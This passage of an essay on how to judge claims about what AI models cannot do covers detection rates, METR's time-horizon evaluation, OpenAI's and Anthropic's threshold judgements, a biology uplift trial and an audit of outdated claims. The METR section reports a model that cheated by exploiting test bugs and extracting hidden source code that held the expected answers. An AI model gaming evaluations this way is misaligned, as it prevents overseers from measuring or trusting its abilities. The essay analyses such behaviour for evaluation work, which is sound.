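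Her testers may also have a blind spot. Suppose there is a 10% chance that they could never find the capability because their harness lacks a tool the model needs. Otherwise, each round of testing has an 80% chance of finding the capability if the model has it. One failed round lowers her estimate from 50% to 22%, and ten failed rounds lower it to 9%. More rounds won't lower it below 9%, because by then the blind spot is the only likely reason for missing the capability. To lower it further, she needs testers who search differently.

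### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

These calculations assume that everyone agrees whether the model succeeded. In June 2026, METR (2026) had trouble deciding this when it tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), the 50% time horizon is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can keep running.

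The model often cheated, meaning that it exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task ruled out. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness. The result depended on what METR did with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
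|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks |

None of the three ways to score a run with a copied answer is a good measure of what the model can do. On Harding and Sharadin's account, a model that copies the answer isn't attempting the task, so counting the run as a failure confuses unwillingness with inability. Counting it as a success credits the model with a skill it didn't use. Leaving it out removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval reaches 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

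METR says that none of these figures is a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond other leading models in software and research, and that it couldn't fully automate AI research. METR based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. In effect, it kept its starting estimate because the test had barely changed it. That is reasonable, but a trend is weak evidence against a sudden jump. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) made a compatible judgement, rating the model below "High" for AI self-improvement.

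METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI could have blocked conclusions that relied on private information. METR says that the company's review didn't change its conclusions, but that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight. It also thinks prompts and task wording affect how often models cheat, so rerunning the long tasks with different instructions might show how much of the spread comes from the model's ability.

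### How OpenAI moved from doubt to a finding

In OpenAI's risk framework, "Critical" is the level above High. A model reaches it in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for GPT-6 Astra, for which it had only a few days of preliminary results. OpenAI had claimed that earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had placed at High, couldn't do these things. It made no claim either way about whether Astra could. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements.

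In *Path to Astra* (2026), published 25 days later, OpenAI assigned Astra the Critical level. Astra had scored 100% on a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because it might have seen that material in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, a widely used browser component. During that test, Astra found and used two unreported flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser's protections and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

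These are successes, so they don't depend on a detection rate. The finding still goes a little beyond them, because the definition refers to many systems and the published examples involve only a few. The finding also depends on the set-up. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with the model on 3 September, says Astra has these abilities "with the right tools and access". The V8 results came from a version with special access for defensive work, and most users get more restricted settings.

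OpenAI went from doubt to a finding in less than four weeks because a few clear successes were enough evidence. Failures on the same tests would have been much less conclusive.

### Anthropic's harder judgement

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns help with making known weapons, and CB-2 concerns help with making new ones. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. It later treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same way for CB-1 and released it with the same protections as Opus 5.

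These judgements need different amounts of evidence. A company can treat a model as having reached CB-1 as a precaution, without proving that it has. Saying that a model is below CB-2 is an inability claim, and if that claim is wrong, the company may release the model with protections that are too weak.

In June, Anthropic also placed Claude Mythos 5 below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The warning is more informative than the verdict, because two models can both be "below CB-2" when the developer is nearly certain about one and has serious doubts about the other. Giving even a rough probability with each verdict would show this difference.

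Anthropic reached the same verdict for Mythos 5.1. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence for that verdict, noted that it depended heavily on labor-intensive evaluations. The newest automated test for CB-2 that MCNAIR knew of dated from May 2026. Expert trials may well be better evidence, but they are slow, expensive, and hard for outsiders to repeat.

The wording of a threshold also matters. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' policies, Anthropic revised its definition of CB-2. The earlier version referred to assisting moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the newer one refers to whether a model could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a reader comparing two verdicts still needs to know which wording each one used.

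Other companies' thresholds are often vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 companies. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. A claim that a model is below a threshold is hard to test if nobody has said what result would count as crossing it.

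### When hidden capabilities become an excuse

Any model might have hidden capabilities, so a critic who raises that possibility against one of these judgements hasn't given a reason to worry about that model more than another. The objection can also make a belief impossible to disprove, because someone who is sure that a model is dangerous can treat success on a test as proof and failure as a sign that the testers didn't look hard enough.

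If a successful search would have raised our mathematician's estimate that the model has the capability, a failed search has to lower it. She started at 50%, with testers who would find the capability 80% of the time if it was there. She had a 40% chance of seeing them succeed, which would have raised her estimate to 100%, and a 60% chance of seeing them fail, which lowers it to 17%. The average of the two estimates, weighted by how likely each was, has to equal the 50% she started with. A critic who says the failure isn't evidence is implying that the search could not have found the capability, and ought to explain why. It would also help if the critic said what search would change their mind.

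Assuming the worst about a model has drawbacks. OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including work on defending computer systems. Such drawbacks may be acceptable, but only if there is some reason to suspect the model.

### What a well-designed negative result supports

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report a good example of a negative result in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading language models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants tried to complete laboratory tasks that together model the process of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques. The models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, ran without the filters that normally block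 dangerous requests.

On the main measure, four of the 77 people with language models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

The study's design makes it much more useful than an anecdote about someone who tried a chatbot and failed. The researchers registered their main measure in advance, and the people who judged the samples didn't know which group they came from. In the cell-culture task, 69% of the people with language models succeeded, which might have looked alarming without a control group, but 55% of the control group succeeded too.

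The result is evidence against large effects. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so it would be surprising if the models had made similar novices five times as likely to finish. Hong and colleagues later combined all the tasks and estimated that the models multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

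The models may still have helped. So few people finished in either group that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. For an effect of that size, it was about as weak a check as the testers with a 30% detection rate. Someone who thought such an effect was 50% likely, and learned only that the trial hadn't detected it, should still think it about 39% likely. The actual numbers are somewhat stronger evidence against it, since the group with language models did slightly worse. There were also signs of a smaller benefit, as more of the people with language models reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

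The trial also doesn't set an upper limit on what the models could do for a more skilled user. Participants had four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for analysis. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. The results also don't apply to later models, and even GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks of the trial.

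Other features of the trial made the work easier than a real project. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, didn't have to obtain the materials themselves, and didn't have to combine the separate tasks into one process. The 5.2% result is therefore also not a good estimate of how many novices could complete the whole process alone.

Experts in the field and people with a record of accurate forecasts had predicted that language models would more than double the trial's success rate, from 12% to 27%. Far fewer people finished than they expected. One trial doesn't establish a general bias, but it does show that forecasters can overestimate what AI will do for people.

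### How claims go out of date

A result about mid-2025 models can be accurate and still mislead someone who reads it as a statement about AI today. *Frontier Lag*, an audit first published in May 2026, measured how often academic papers are written in a way that could lead readers to make that mistake. It covered 18,574 papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law, education and programming.

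The audit compared the best model in each paper with the best one available at the time of testing, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The median gap was 10.45 points. The frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year over the period, so the typical paper tested a model about ten months behind. That figure is uncertain because most papers don't give their test dates, so the audit usually assumed a date 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and could be compared, the gap was 3.52 points, or between three and four months of progress.

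The papers' claims were often broader than their tests. An estimated 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI or language models in general. A reader of such an abstract may conclude that AI can't do something, when the evidence is that one model failed in one set-up. The papers also often left out details of the set-up. Among those with available full text that tested a model capable of extended reasoning, only 21% reported whether extended reasoning was switched on.

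The audit didn't rerun any experiments, so it can't show how many conclusions would change with a newer model. It also found no evidence that papers with negative conclusions used older models than papers with positive ones. Reported limits and reported successes from old models are equally worth checking before anyone relies on them for a newer model.

A claim about AI in general can go out of date faster than one about a particular model, because it may become false as soon as a company releases a new model.

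### What a careful claim states

A careful claim about a model's limits includes the exact model version, the set-up, the effort put into elicitation, the budget and the date. The audit proposes a 13-item checklist for academic papers, of which at least three should be reported: the version, whether the claim is about the frontier or a particular class of model, and whether reasoning was on. These three would take about two sentences, by the audit's estimate, and are enough to identify what was tested. A claim that a model can't do something also needs evidence of how well the testers searched for ways to elicit the ability.

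Our mathematician might report her result like this:

> Between 1 and 21 September 2026, three testers who know the proof language spent 200 hours and $20,000 of computing on version 4.2 of the model. They tried two harnesses, both with feedback from the checker, and fine-tuned the model on up to 5,000 proofs. With the best set-up, the model proved 4 of 300 theorems drawn at random from the bank. The testers used the same methods on ten other models with planted skills and found the skill in eight.

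That report only records what happened. If she also wants to say what other people could do, she can add her estimate and its assumptions. Before the search, she thought there was a 30% chance that somebody with this budget could get the model to prove most of the bank. She assumes a detection rate of 70%, a little below the measured 80%, because planted skills may be easier to find. Her estimate after the search is therefore about 11%, for this version and the methods available in September 2026. A reader who thinks her testers were worse than that can use a lower detection rate. At 40%, the chance would be about 20%.
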